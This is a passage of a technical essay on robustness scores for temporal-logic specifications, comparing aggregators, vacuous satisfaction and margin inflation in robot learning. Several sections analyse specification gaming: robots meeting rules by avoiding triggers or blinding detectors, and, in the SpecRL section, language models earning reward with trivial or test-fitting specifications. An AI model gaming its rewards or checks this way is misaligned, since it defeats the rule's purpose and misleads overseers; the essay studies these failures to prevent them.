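| Log-sum-exp, β = 10 | 0.06 | −0.10 | −0.21 |
| AGM | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Weighted average, ν = 3 | 0.11 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| SSS, μ = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.33 | −0.10 |

Like the mean, SSS gives Q a positive score and ranks it first. Log-sum-exp also ranks Q first when β is 1, and it gives P a negative score even though P passes. When β is 10, it ranks the three trajectories sensibly and gives their scores the right signs. So the amount of compensation can depend on a parameter that engineers usually think of as controlling numerical accuracy.

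AGM gives the correct signs, but Q's score is only a third of its actual shortfall because the formula divides by the number of requirements. If the specification had seven more requirements and Q met them all, the same violation would score −0.01. Adding easy requirements to a specification therefore makes each violation count less. This matters when a designer subtracts energy use or some other penalty from the score, because a small reduction in that penalty could then outweigh a violation.

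### How much failure can a surplus buy?

SSS limits compensation by penalizing the gap between the best and worst margins. If a robot keeps Q's speed and goal margins but passes people more closely, its SSS score stays above P's until the passing distance falls to about 0.7 m, and stays positive until about 0.4 m. If the robot hits someone while moving at 0.1 m/s and stops exactly at the goal, its margins are −1 for distance, 1.9 for speed and 0.5 for the goal. Their mean is 0.47, but SSS gives −0.29. The penalty keeps good speed and goal margins from offsetting a collision, but it still allows a robot to pass people well inside the 1 m limit.

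Singh and Saha prove that SSS has a property they call aggregate soundness. The score is positive if every margin is positive, and negative if the margins add up to less than zero. When some requirements fail but the sum is positive, the score can have either sign. So a positive score guarantees only that the surpluses exceed the shortfalls in total. That total has little meaning if the margins are in different units, such as metres and metres per second.

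None of this fixes the scale problem. SSS gives Sato and colleagues' parked car about 18.6 and their nearly successful drive about −5.7. The minimum also ranked the parked car first, but at least gave it a negative score.

AGM's rescaling helps with units but doesn't prevent margin inflation over time. Its "eventually" operator averages the positive margins over the whole window, so a robot that reaches the goal early and waits there scores higher than one that arrives just before the deadline. Mehdipour and colleagues consider this an advantage, because behaviour that satisfies a requirement at many moments is less likely to fail when a disturbance disrupts one of them. Varnai and Dimarogonas object that the designer may not want the robot to arrive sooner or stay longer. For example, a parcel robot with other deliveries to make would waste time by waiting at the goal.

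Unlike the minimum, AGM also doesn't guarantee that a disturbance smaller than the score can't cause a failure. P has an AGM score of 0.20, but it would fail if it stopped 0.11 m further from the goal.

### What shadow-lifting requires

Varnai and Dimarogonas introduced a formal condition for aggregators that avoid masking. An aggregator A is shadow-lifting if, wherever all the margins equal the same nonzero number ρ, its derivative with respect to each margin is positive:

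∂A/∂ρᵢ > 0 at ρ₁ = … = ρₙ = ρ ≠ 0.

Trajectory R is such a point. A shadow-lifting score rises when any one of R's margins improves, so hill climbing can fix the requirements one at a time. If an aggregator is smooth at that point, treats the requirements alike and returns ρ when every margin is ρ, its derivative with respect to each margin must be exactly 1/n. Singh and Saha list log-sum-exp as failing the shadow-lifting condition, but its derivative at equal margins is also 1/n, so it passes.

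The condition covers only points where all the margins are equal, so it allows plenty of masking elsewhere. Both AGM and the weighted average are shadow-lifting. Yet Q's speed margin could fall from 1.5 to 0.01 without changing its AGM score, because AGM counts every satisfied requirement as zero once another one fails. The weighted average scores Q higher than R by less than one ten-millionth, a difference that any noise in the simulator would hide.

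Shadow-lifting also doesn't determine whether the run with margins of 0.9, 1.2 and 0.1 ranks above the run with 0.11 on every requirement. AGM gives the first run about 0.66 and SSS gives it about 0.60, so both rank it higher. The weighted average gives the first run 0.10 and the second 0.11, so it ranks the second higher, as the minimum does.

Shadow-lifting also makes the score depend on how the designer groups the requirements. Varnai and Dimarogonas compare the margins (1, 1, 1 + ε) with (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε). If grouping made no difference, you could merge the repeated values in each list, leaving 1 and 1 + ε both times, and the two lists would get the same score. But shadow-lifting requires the second list to score higher.

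The order in which requirements are combined can change the sign of the overall score. Singh and Saha describe a moment in the run of a one-legged robot when the margins for forward motion, height and body angle are −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90. Combining all three at once with SSS gives 0.13. Combining height and angle first, then adding forward motion, gives −0.08. Logically identical specifications could therefore differ in whether they reward this moment.

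### Why no "and" can be sound, idempotent and smooth

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no smooth, idempotent aggregator can combine the soundness of the minimum with the gradients of the mean. Idempotent means that A(ρ, ρ) = ρ, so stating the same requirement twice doesn't change the score. Smooth means that the score has no jumps or kinks, so when several margins change slightly, the score changes by approximately the sum of each margin's change multiplied by its derivative.

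Suppose an "and" of two margins, A(ρ₁, ρ₂), has all three properties.

1. Hold ρ₂ at some positive value and let ρ₁ rise from below zero to above it. By soundness, the score goes from negative to positive. Since it has no jumps, it must pass through zero when ρ₁ does, so A(0, ρ₂) = 0.
2. This is true for every positive ρ₂, and idempotence gives A(0, 0) = 0. So if both margins start at zero and only ρ₂ rises, the score stays at zero. Its derivative with respect to ρ₂ at that point is therefore 0. The same reasoning gives a derivative of 0 with respect to ρ₁.
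3. Now raise both margins from zero to a small number ε. Since the score is smooth, it should change by about 0 · ε + 0 · ε = 0. But idempotence requires A(ε, ε) = ε, which is a contradiction.

The trouble occurs at the boundary between failing and passing, where a designer most needs good guidance. Each aggregator lacks at least one useful property there. The minimum is sound and idempotent but not smooth, log-sum-exp is smooth but neither idempotent nor sound, and SSS is smooth and idempotent but not sound.

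AGM is sound and idempotent, but it is discontinuous. For example, with a speed margin of 0.8 and a goal margin of 0.4, AGM jumps from 0 to about 0.36 when the clearance margin rises from exactly 0 to slightly above 0.

Varnai and Dimarogonas settle for a weaker form of smoothness, which permits kinks where two or more margins tie for lowest. They also want the score to lie between the lowest and highest margins, and to double when every margin doubles. They acknowledge that when these conditions are combined with shadow-lifting, doing better on one requirement can lower the score.

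Suppose one margin stays at −1 while the other rises from −1. With ν = 3, the score climbs from −1 to about −0.92 when the second margin reaches −0.6, then falls to −0.97 when that margin reaches 0 and its requirement is met. The formula limits compensation so tightly that it lowers the score for some of the improvement it was meant to reward.

### A robot with two goals

Varnai and Dimarogonas compared the minimum, AGM and the weighted average by simulating a robot that had to keep returning to two small circular regions, with no more than 4 seconds between visits to each. They also wanted it to use little energy and to enter each region by a margin of at least 0.05. Of the two candidate patterns of movement, one was feasible, but the other required the robot to cover a distance of 1.11 in one second, slightly more than its top speed of 1 allowed.

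The learning algorithm repeatedly tried controllers similar to the current one and moved towards those with the lowest loss, which included energy use and a penalty for a negative score. In some runs, a feedback controller also nudged the robot towards the right region at the right time. The table shows how often each aggregator led to the feasible pattern in 25 runs.

| Aggregator | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
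|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| AGM | 48% | 28% | 92% |
| Weighted average | 60% | 100% | 100% |

AGM did worst in every column, and weak guidance made its results worse. Varnai and Dimarogonas conjecture that AGM rewards increases in individual margins too much, which leads the learner into the infeasible pattern. They also suspect that the algorithm handled AGM's jumps poorly. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, so it is only suggestive evidence against compensation.

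In the runs that succeeded, the weighted average met the specification 20–25% sooner than the minimum. Without guidance, though, it succeeded in 15 runs, compared with 21 for the minimum. With so few runs, that difference could be chance, but it provides no evidence that using the weighted average made the right answer easier to find.

Path-planning results are more favorable to AGM. In *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026), a simulated wheeled robot had to visit one region, go around an obstacle and finish in a second region. A planner based on the minimum failed, with a score of about −0.35, while two AGM planners reached about 0.93 and 0.95. The AGM planners also had special rules for balancing several requirements, so the aggregator may not account for the whole difference.

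### Six simulated robots

Singh and Saha ran the broadest comparison, using six standard simulated robots from the gym reinforcement-learning tasks. Each specification requires the robot to exceed a modest speed at some point in every short window of time. All except HalfCheetah's also include safety requirements. Hopper, a one-legged robot, must exceed a speed of 0.5 within 15 time steps while keeping its body above a height of 0.7 and its angle within 1 radian of upright.

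At each step, the learner received the current score as its reward. Singh and Saha then tested each trained controller with 100 random seeds. The table gives the average distance covered, with the number of safe runs out of 100 in brackets. A run counts as safe only if it meets the safety requirements at every moment.

| Robot | Minimum | Log-sum-exp | AGM | Weighted average | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
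| HalfCheetah | 307.7 | 111.9 | 406.3 | 471.3 | 541.9 |
| Hopper | 12.1 (99) | 0.0 (0) | 12.7 (0) | 14.0 (100) | 17.3 (100) |
| Ant | 35.0 (99) | 0.3 (100) | 40.0 (100) | 38.6 (100) | 85.0 (100) |
| Walker | 8.6 (99) | −0.1 (0) | −0.1 (0) | −4.5 (94) | 18.7 (100) |
| Swimmer | −1.6 (100) | 0.3 (100) | 0.8 (100) | 0.1 (3) | 7.2 (99) |
| Humanoid | 6.7 (99) | 2.3 (100) | 18.4 (100) | 7.9 (100) | 26.8 (100) |

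The results in the SSS column should surprise anyone worried about compensation. SSS is the only one of these aggregators that can give a positive score when one of three requirements has failed. It produced the longest distance on every robot, yet it also had 99 or 100 safe runs wherever the specification included safety. If the learner was trading safety for speed, it gave up some of the safety margin but almost never violated the safety requirement. Walker's average margin, measured with the minimum, was 0.59 under SSS and 0.71 when the minimum was the reward. For Ant and Humanoid, the differences were 0.02 and 0.01.

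These robots may be an easy case, however. A Hopper that falls over cannot keep hopping, so it needs to stay safe to go fast over a whole run. The delivery robot has no such reason to keep its distance, because passing close to somebody doesn't slow it down and may save time. A benchmark where violating one requirement helps satisfy another would be a harder test of SSS.

Hopper's result under AGM looks like a case of surpluses offsetting a failure. The robot travelled slightly further than it did under the minimum and had an average margin of 0.58, but it broke a safety requirement at least once in each of its 100 runs. However, one reported score gives reason to doubt that the robot trained on the original AGM. Singh and Saha report an AGM score of −2.01 for a moment when Hopper's margins were −0.44, 0.52 and 0.90. The original formula averages violations, so it cannot return anything below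 −0.44 for those margins. Applied to all three at once, it gives −0.15.

The log-sum-exp results are also hard to interpret because Singh and Saha set β to 1. At that setting, the formula's error can reach 3 over a window of about 20 steps, while Hopper's angle margin cannot exceed 1. A larger β might have done much better. The 100 runs in each cell all test one trained controller, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the training were repeated.

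Swimmer, a chain of three segments in a pool, shows the opposite problem. Under the minimum, it was safe in all 100 runs but drifted backwards by 1.6. The safety requirements limit how far its joints bend, and these limits are easy to meet if it hardly moves forward. Its average margin was 0.37, the same as under SSS, where it swam forward by 7.2. The margins can match because the specification requires only one fast moment in each window, so a robot could satisfy it by rocking to and fro. Compensation was useful here because, once the joint margins were the lowest, more speed still raised the score under SSS but not under the minimum.

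HalfCheetah illustrates what happens when that credit continues. Its only requirement is a speed above 0.1, and under SSS its average margin was 12. Singh and Saha also trained it for longer. Distance rose from 416 after one million steps to 432 after 1.5 million and 464 after two million, but the standard deviation between test runs rose from 8 to 146 and then 206. The robot now ran so fast that its front leg sometimes hit its back leg. (Its average margins in this experiment were above 200, so the reward was probably based on distance instead of speed, and the numbers are not comparable with those in the table.)

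The cheetah robot had met its requirement long before its legs began to collide. Further training increased the margin unnecessarily and made the robot less reliable. A cap on the margin would have removed the incentive to keep accelerating.

### Does a reward need to be sound?

Singh and Saha argue that soundness is irrelevant when a score serves as a reward. An overambitious specification may be impossible to satisfy, yet training on it can still produce good behaviour. Training on a strict version and a relaxed version could lead to the same behaviour, which would score negative under the strict version and positive under the relaxed one. The sign would then depend on the specification's thresholds rather than the quality of the behaviour.

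This is correct about the sign. Subtracting 1 from every trajectory's score may leave no score positive, but it doesn't change the ranking, so a planner will choose the same trajectory. However, a sound score also guarantees that every trajectory that meets the specification scores higher than every trajectory that violates it. SSS breaks this guarantee when it ranks Q above P, and adding or subtracting a constant cannot repair that.

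Even for the minimum, the guarantee is weaker in reinforcement learning, because the learner maximizes an average over many runs. Suppose one controller always produces trajectories like P, with a minimum of 0.1. Another produces a minimum of 0.5 on half its runs and −0.1 on the other half. The second has the higher average, 0.2, although it violates the specification half the time. Summing rewards over the steps of a single run permits the same trade. A learner therefore loses less by giving up soundness than a planner choosing a single trajectory would.

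Singh and Saha also varied how much forward progress the specification required when they trained Hopper with SSS, and the results don't fit their claim that strict and relaxed specifications lead to the same behaviour. With a threshold of 0.1, Hopper covered 15.9 and was safe in all 100 runs. With 0.5, it covered 20.7 and was again safe in all 100 runs. With thresholds of 1 and 2, it covered −0.02 and was never safe.

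Their explanation is that the higher thresholds force the robot to jump too fast and fall, but a robot that covers no distance has hardly jumped. Another possibility is that the robot learns to fall because the standard Hopper task ends when it does. If every step earns a negative reward, falling at once gives the highest total. Where zero sits on the reward scale would then determine whether staying upright increases the total.

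A designer can use different scores for training and evaluation. Singh and Saha trained with SSS but judged safety with the minimum, and Sato and colleagues made the same split with their ranks. Checking the minimum would reject Q, but it would not help a search that had already settled on trajectories like Q. The check also covers only what the specification contains, so the Swimmer that drifted backwards still passed its safety check 100 times out of 100.

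## Can a rule be satisfied without doing what it is for?

A robot can meet many safety requirements by hardly moving, as the Swimmer did. It can also easily meet a rule of the form "if A, then B" by never letting A happen, because the rule holds whenever A is false, whether or not B happens. This is called vacuous satisfaction. Zhang and colleagues note that most industrial specifications have this if-then form, in which a trigger, A, must always lead to a countermeasure, B.

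### A robot that avoids people

Suppose the delivery robot has an extra rule: if a person is within 3 m, keep the speed below 0.5 m/s. Read as "not A, or B", the rule has this margin at each moment:

max(distance − 3, 0.5 − speed).

The score is the lowest margin in the run, and the robot can raise it by slowing down or by keeping away from people. Speed can't fall below zero, so slowing down can't raise the second term above 0.5, but the first term keeps growing with the robot's distance from the nearest person. A robot that slows to 0.3 m/s in good time before passing somebody scores 0.2, while one that stays in a storeroom 20 m from anyone scores 17.

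The storeroom robot has not broken the rule, so its positive margin is correct. But it delivers nothing, and the 17 doesn't measure how it would behave around people. While it keeps its distance, its speed doesn't affect the score, so training on this score doesn't teach it to slow down. It might be driving at full speed the first time somebody walks into the storeroom.

The requirement to reach the goal can prevent this, depending on how the two margins are combined. If the storeroom is 8 m from the goal, the goal margin is −7.5, and so is the minimum of the two margins, which is well below the minimum for any successful delivery. The mean, however, is 4.75, while a careful delivery with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 has a mean of only 0.15. Under the mean, a large margin on a vacuously satisfied rule can offset failure on another rule, and only the size of the building limits that margin.

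### Four fuzzy versions of "if"

Fuzzy logic has several formulas for "if A then B". In the table below, a is the truth value of A and c is the truth value of B. The first three are "not A, or B" with different versions of "or". The Gödel implication instead returns the largest truth value b for which the minimum of a and b is at most c.

The two derivatives are the rates at which the rule's truth value rises as B becomes truer and as A becomes less true. They determine how training corrects a network that breaks the rule. The last column applies each formula to the rule "all ravens are black" and shows where gradient ascent ends if the network starts with a confidence of 0.6 in "raven" and 0.5 in "black" and both can move freely.

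| Implication | Truth value | Rate for raising B | Rate for lowering A | Final raven, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if c > 1 − a, otherwise 0 | 1 if c < 1 − a, otherwise 0 | 0.6, 1 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − a + ac | a | 1 − c | 0.33, 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − a + c, 1) | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c | 1 if a > c, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6, 0.6 |

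Van Krieken and colleagues use the Reichenbach case, with final values rounded to 0.3 for "raven" and 1 for "black", as an example of counterintuitive behaviour. At the start, the gradient raises "black" at a rate of 0.6 and lowers "raven" at a rate of 0.5. Both changes continue until "black" reaches 1. If a is the value of "raven" and c the value of "black", a² − (1 − c)² stays at 0.11, so "raven" ends at √0.11 (about 0.33). The gradient raised "black" because the network initially gave "raven" a value of 0.6, but the final value implies that the bird probably isn't a raven.

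With slightly different starting values, 0.5 for "raven" and 0.4 for "black", "raven" falls to 0 while "black" rises to about 0.67 and stops. The rule is then completely true, but only vacuously, because the value for "raven" is 0.

*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) begins with a short story in which a network correctly identifies a white raven and gets the reply "Thou are not a raven." A supervisor who knows only the rule that ravens are black can respond to such a report in four ways: conclude that the raven was black, conclude that the white thing wasn't a raven, distrust both observations, or accept an exception. Van Krieken and colleagues argue that "not a raven" is usually the best guess, because most things in the world are neither black nor ravens, but that guess can be wrong, as it is in the story.

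The rule's truth value also doesn't show how much of it is vacuous. A network that reports a thousand black ravens and one white raven gets the same score as one that reports a thousand green apples and one white raven.

### How often is lowering A correct?

Van Krieken and colleagues measured this in their experiment with handwritten digits. For each implication, they calculated how much of the gradient went into raising B. They then used the true labels, hidden from the network, to find how much of each kind of correction was in the right direction.

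| Implication | Accuracy on new digits | Share of gradient raising B | Correct when raising B | Correct when lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene-Dienes | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | never lowers A |
| No rules | 95.2% | | | |

With the Reichenbach implication, 91% of the gradient made the rules truer by making A less true. Of that portion, 98% was correct, so little of it was evasion, and the network beat the one trained without rules. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications provide the cleanest test, because they have the same derivative for B and differ only in whether they lower A. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.5% when A was not lowered, which is worse than using no rules. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) reports almost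 the same drop with a simpler training algorithm, from 97.0% to 90.6%.

The 98% shows that lowering A is usually correct in this experiment, but not that the formula lowers A in the right cases. One rule begins "if both pictures show a zero", which is true of only about one pair in a hundred, so lowering A for random pairs would be correct about 99% of the time. Raising B at random would be correct about 10% of the time, so the Reichenbach implication did well on those cases and the Gödel implication did worse than chance. The Gödel implication raises B even when the network is fairly sure that both A and B are false.

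### A network that stopped seeing blue

Lowering A can also ruin a network. He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, use the term "implication bias" for the tendency to satisfy rules by lowering A. They built a small data set of coloured shapes in which everything blue is a circle and every circle is blue, with similar pairings for three other colours. The network had labels for the shapes but not the colours, and one rule, which was "if blue, then circle" in one version and "if circle, then blue" in the other.

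The network started out predicting the colours correctly, but after training with the Reichenbach implication, it no longer predicted blue for anything. Most objects were neither blue nor circular, so they already satisfied the rule. But when a and c are both 0, the rate for lowering A is 1 − c = 1, its highest value. The many irrelevant objects therefore kept lowering A and outweighed the few relevant ones. In one version, the network also began to get shapes wrong, even though it had labels for them.

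He and colleagues say that the bias may be harmless if the rules are complete, labels are plentiful and the training method is robust. This probably explains why lowering A helped with the digits, where the network had some labels for every digit and rules about all ten. In the colour experiment, it had only one rule and no colour labels.

Van Krieken et al. proposed sigmoidal implications, which pass the rule's truth value through an S-shaped curve. The curve is almost flat near 1, so cases that already satisfy the rule have little influence. At the setting they preferred, it is about 23 times steeper at a truth value of 0.5 than at 1. This raised the share of the gradient going to B from 9% to 14%. Accuracy stayed at 96.3% with the main training algorithm and rose from 96.9% to 97.3% with the simpler one. He et al. show that the curve never changes the direction of the gradient, so a sigmoidal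 implication reduces but does not remove the incentive to lower A.

The remedy proposed by He and colleagues gives less weight to cases with a low loss, where the rule is already nearly true. One version ignores every case whose loss is below a threshold. They tested it on photographs arranged as sums, with each of ten kinds of object standing for a digit. With one labelled photograph of each kind, accuracy was 86% with this version and 19% with the ordinary fuzzy loss. The benefit was much smaller in a second task, which used rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish" to help sort photographs into 100 classes. The best version reached 23.6% accuracy, compared with 22.9% for the ordinary loss and 23.0% without rules. They attribute this to the weaker rules, since knowing that something is a fish doesn't reveal which kind of fish it is.

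A low loss can mean that A and B are both true or that A is false, and this remedy treats the two cases alike. This hardly matters for a classifier, because neither case needs correcting. But the remedy wouldn't get the delivery robot out of the storeroom, because every moment there has a low loss and so the whole run would be ignored in training.

### Inference or evasion?

When a classifier lowers its confidence in "raven", a label can show whether the correction was right, because the classifier's answer doesn't change the picture. An agent, however, can change whether A is true. When the robot drives away, "a person is near" becomes false, so a label would show no mistake.

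Whether this counts as evasion depends on the rule's purpose. "If a person is near, slow down" exists to prevent injuries, and a robot in an empty storeroom injures nobody. A robot that takes a quieter corridor may even serve that purpose better than one that slows down in a busy corridor. The storeroom robot fails because it makes no deliveries, and another requirement has to cover that.

A robot could satisfy the rule "if someone requests a parcel, deliver it within ten minutes" by switching off its receiver so that no requests arrive. That defeats the rule's purpose, which is to get people their parcels. A useful test is to ask whether the person who wrote the rule would be content if its condition never occurred. This is true of the speed rule but not the parcel rule.

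Some systems both classify and act. If training on the speed rule also adjusts the robot's person detector, the robot could satisfy the rule by failing to detect people, which is more dangerous than avoiding them.

### Separating the trigger from the response

Ferrère, Nickovic and colleagues (2019), in *Interface-Aware Signal Temporal Logic*, studied a rule much like the one about parcels, in which a grant signal must reach 4 within 2 time units whenever a request signal reaches 4. In their example, the requests peak at 5 and the grant signal never gets above 1. The grant signal falls short by 3, but the standard margin is −1, because the smallest change that would satisfy the rule is to weaken the requests by 1 so that they no longer count as requests.

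Interface-aware STL fixes this by having the engineer declare which signals are inputs and which are outputs. It then computes two numbers:

- output robustness, the margin when the inputs are fixed and only the outputs can change;
- input vacuity, the amount by which the inputs can change while still settling the verdict whatever the outputs do.

The failed requests have an output robustness of −3 and an input vacuity of 0. If the requests peak at 2 instead, they never trigger the rule, so the output robustness is infinite and the input vacuity is 2.

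Ferrère and colleagues also tested a simulated engine. When the accelerator angle jumps by more than 10 degrees, the air-to-fuel ratio must stay within 1% of its reference value. In one test, the accelerator jumped by only 9.95 degrees, so the rule was not triggered. The ratio stayed inside the limit, and the standard margin of 0.08 made the test look like a narrow pass. We can tell that the rule was not triggered from the infinite output robustness and the input vacuity of 0.05.

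The separation also helps with falsification. When Ferrère and colleagues measured the accelerator angle in revolutions instead of degrees, the search based on the standard margin stayed at 0.028 for all 100 attempts, while the search based on output robustness found a violation after 88. Neither search found a violation on an industrial model of a hydrogen fuel cell. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software library for monitoring robots and other physical systems, which includes interface-aware STL.

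Output robustness is useful to a tester, who minimizes it and so avoids vacuous runs. It would be a bad reward for the delivery robot, which would maximize it. If the designer declares the distance to people an input, the storeroom run has infinite output robustness, the best possible score. The problem is that output robustness treats inputs as fixed, but the robot's movements affect its distance to people. If the designer instead declares distance an output, output robustness equals the standard margin, and the storeroom run scores 17 again.

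Input vacuity works better as a check. With distance as the input, the storeroom run has an input vacuity of 17, and a designer could reject every run with a value above zero. But a single genuine trigger lowers the value to zero, so a robot could pass the check by driving slowly past one person and avoiding everyone else.

Vacuity checking comes from model checking, in which a program tests whether every possible behaviour of a system satisfies a formula. A vacuity check tests whether any part of the formula makes no difference to the result. For the speed rule, you could replace "the speed is below 0.5 m/s" with a statement that is always false. If the rule still holds, none of the robot's possible behaviours bring it near a person. This covers far more than one recorded run, but it too does not flag a robot that rarely meets people.

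Testers can also make sure that A happens. Ferrère and colleagues describe a method by Dokhanchi and colleagues that first searches for inputs that make A true, then for inputs that make B false. The designer of the delivery robot could similarly place people along every route to the goal. The robot would then have to either slow down or fail to deliver, and a failure to deliver would show up in the goal margin.

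### Giving no reward for trivial specifications

Vacuous satisfaction is also a problem when an AI system writes the specification. In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification is itself an implication that if the input meets the "requires" condition, the output will meet the "ensures" condition. The verifier proves that the program meets the specification, but it doesn't check whether the specification is useful. A specification can therefore pass with "ensures true", which holds for any output, or "requires false", which no input can meet.

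Huang and colleagues reward a model in four stages. It earns 0.05 for producing readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles and 0.30 if the verifier accepts it. The last stage uses a set of wrong answers that the program could never produce, and the model earns up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of them its specification rules out.

Without further safeguards, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. A model could therefore learn to write trivial specifications before it learned to write good ones. Huang and colleagues give zero reward if the specification is trivial, or if the model changes the program or adds an "assume" statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof.

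This removes the most tempting shortcut, but weak specifications still earn a good reward. One example is a program that finds the largest number in a list. A specification for non-empty lists might require only that the answer be at least as large as every number in the list, which allows an answer of 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. This specification rules out one of four wrong answers and earns a reward of 0.625. A stronger version, which also requires the answer to be in the list, rules out three and earns 0.875.

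A reward for ruling out wrong answers needs to be balanced by a reward for passing the verifier. When Huang and colleagues removed the verification reward in training one model, its specifications ruled out 29% of the wrong answers, up from 22%, but the verifier accepted fewer of the specifications than it had before reinforcement learning began. The model had learned to write specifications that rejected the wrong answers in the test set without describing the program correctly.

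In another of their examples, a program searches a list for a name and returns "found" or "not found". The reference specification requires only that the name be in the list if the program returns "found", so a program that always returns "not found" would satisfy it. This specification ruled out only two of eight wrong answers. The model trained with SpecRL wrote a specification that requires the program to return "found" if and only if the name is in the list, which ruled out all eight.

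Two-way rules are not a general solution, because they are correct only when A is the sole reason for B. The delivery robot should slow down for people, but also on ramps and wet floors, so a rule to slow down only when a person is near would be wrong. He and colleagues tried converting their one-way rules for sums into two-way rules. When some of the rules were missing, the conversion introduced false information and didn't improve accuracy.

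## Is a larger margin better once a requirement is met?

An optimizer keeps enlarging a margin after the requirement is met. The storeroom robot's margin of 17 is an extreme example of this problem. The margin measures how large a disturbance the behaviour can tolerate, so the extra margin is useful only if disturbances that large are likely.

### What extra margin buys

Suppose the delivery robot's distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. If the measured clearance margin is 0.1 m, the true margin is negative about 16% of the time. At 0.3 m this falls to about 0.13%, and at 0.5 m to about one in 3.5 million, so increasing the margin from 0.1 m to 0.5 m is worthwhile. A robot that stays 10 m from everyone has a margin of 9 m, and the last 8.5 m raise the score by 8.5 but make no practical difference to safety. The same is true of model errors. If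 a simulator can overestimate clearance by up to 0.4 m, a margin of 0.4 m is enough to allow for that error, and a larger one adds no further protection against it.

A margin can also introduce preferences that nobody stated. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) had a simulated car follow another that sped up and braked erratically. The specification required the following car to settle at a distance between 15 and 50. The margin peaks at 17.5, when the distance is 32.5. Some buffer on both sides is sensible behind an erratic driver, but the margin counts both errors equally, even though leaving the band at the near end risks a crash and leaving it at the far end only wastes road.

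### The same rule with a different ranking

Because of the scale problem, a change of units can reorder behaviours that all meet the specification. In another experiment, Kapoor and colleagues balanced a pole on a cart. The cart had to stay within 0.1 of the centre of its track and the pole within 12° of upright. Consider two controllers that both meet this specification:

| Controller | Cart strays by up to | Pole leans by up to | Margin, angle in degrees | Margin, angle in radians |
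|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.02 | 10° | 0.08 | 0.035 |
| Second | 0.05 | 2° | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first controller scores higher if the angle is measured in degrees, and the second scores higher if it is measured in radians. In degrees, the pole can lean almost to its limit before the angle affects the score.

With a single requirement, the conversion would not change how individual runs rank, and neither would any other rescaling that preserves order and keeps zero at zero. But rescaling can change which policy scores higher once a learner averages over several runs. The rules "distance is above 1" and "distance squared is above 1" are true in the same situations, and programmers often use the second because it is quicker to compute. Suppose one policy always passes people at 2 m, while another passes at 1.2 m half the time and at 2.6 m the other half. Their average margins are 1 and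 0.9 under the first rule, but 3 and 3.1 under the second.

The probability of satisfying the specification depends only on signs, so none of these conversions affects it.

### Expected margin or probability of satisfaction?

Suppose policy A always has a margin of 0.1, while policy B has a margin of 2 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. B's expected margin is 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 1 = 1.1, compared with 0.1 for A. A learner that maximizes the average will therefore choose B, even though B violates the specification 30% of the time. To reverse the choice by penalizing violations more heavily, the designer would have to multiply negative margins by more than about 4.3.

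In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) compared maximizing the probability that a run satisfies the specification with maximizing the expected margin. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. Their simulated robot moved between the squares of a grid and sometimes slipped into the wrong one.

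| Task | Objective in training | Average margin | Runs that satisfied the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 7 steps | Probability | 0.523 | 99.9% |
| | Margin | 1.497 | 100% |
| Keep returning to two regions | Probability | 0.084 | 73.2% |
| | Margin | 0.422 | 93.6% |

In the first task, training on the margin nearly tripled the margin but hardly changed the success rate. The robot went one square deeper into the region, which was harmless because it had time to spare.

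In the second task, training on the margin also produced a much higher success rate. Aksaray and colleagues attribute this to the "partial credit" that the margin gives to runs that nearly succeed, whereas a learner rewarded only for satisfaction searches at random until it happens to succeed. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Jones, Aksaray and colleagues found an even larger gap on a similar task. After 1200 training runs, the policy trained on the margin always satisfied the specification, and the one trained on probability never did. With unlimited training, the policy trained on probability should do at least as well as the other. The margin also helps when a specification is impossible to meet, because every policy then has zero probability of success, but the margin is still largest for the one that comes closest.

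These experiments are a weak test of whether a learner would choose something like policy B. In the second grid task, the robot's position is always the centre of a square, 0.5 from the edges, so every successful run has a margin of 0.5 and the learner could not get a larger one by taking risks.

The reward also differed from the expected margin. Q-learning needs a reward at each step, so Aksaray and colleagues replaced the minimum and maximum over time with log-sum-exp and then dropped the logarithm. The reward at each step is −exp(−βρ) for an "always" specification and exp(βρ) for an "eventually" specification, where ρ is the margin at that step and β = 50. They argue that dropping the logarithm doesn't change the best policy because the logarithm is an increasing function. This is true when comparing individual runs, but dropping it can change which policy is best when averaging over random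 runs.

If each run consists of one step, the "always" reward averages about −0.007 for policy A and −1.6 · 10²¹ for policy B, so the learner avoids B's violations almost no matter what it must give up. The "eventually" reward averages about 148 for A and 1.9 · 10⁴³ for B, so the learner would take B's gamble even if it rarely succeeded. The second grid task used an "always" specification, so its reward penalized violations far more than an ordinary average would.

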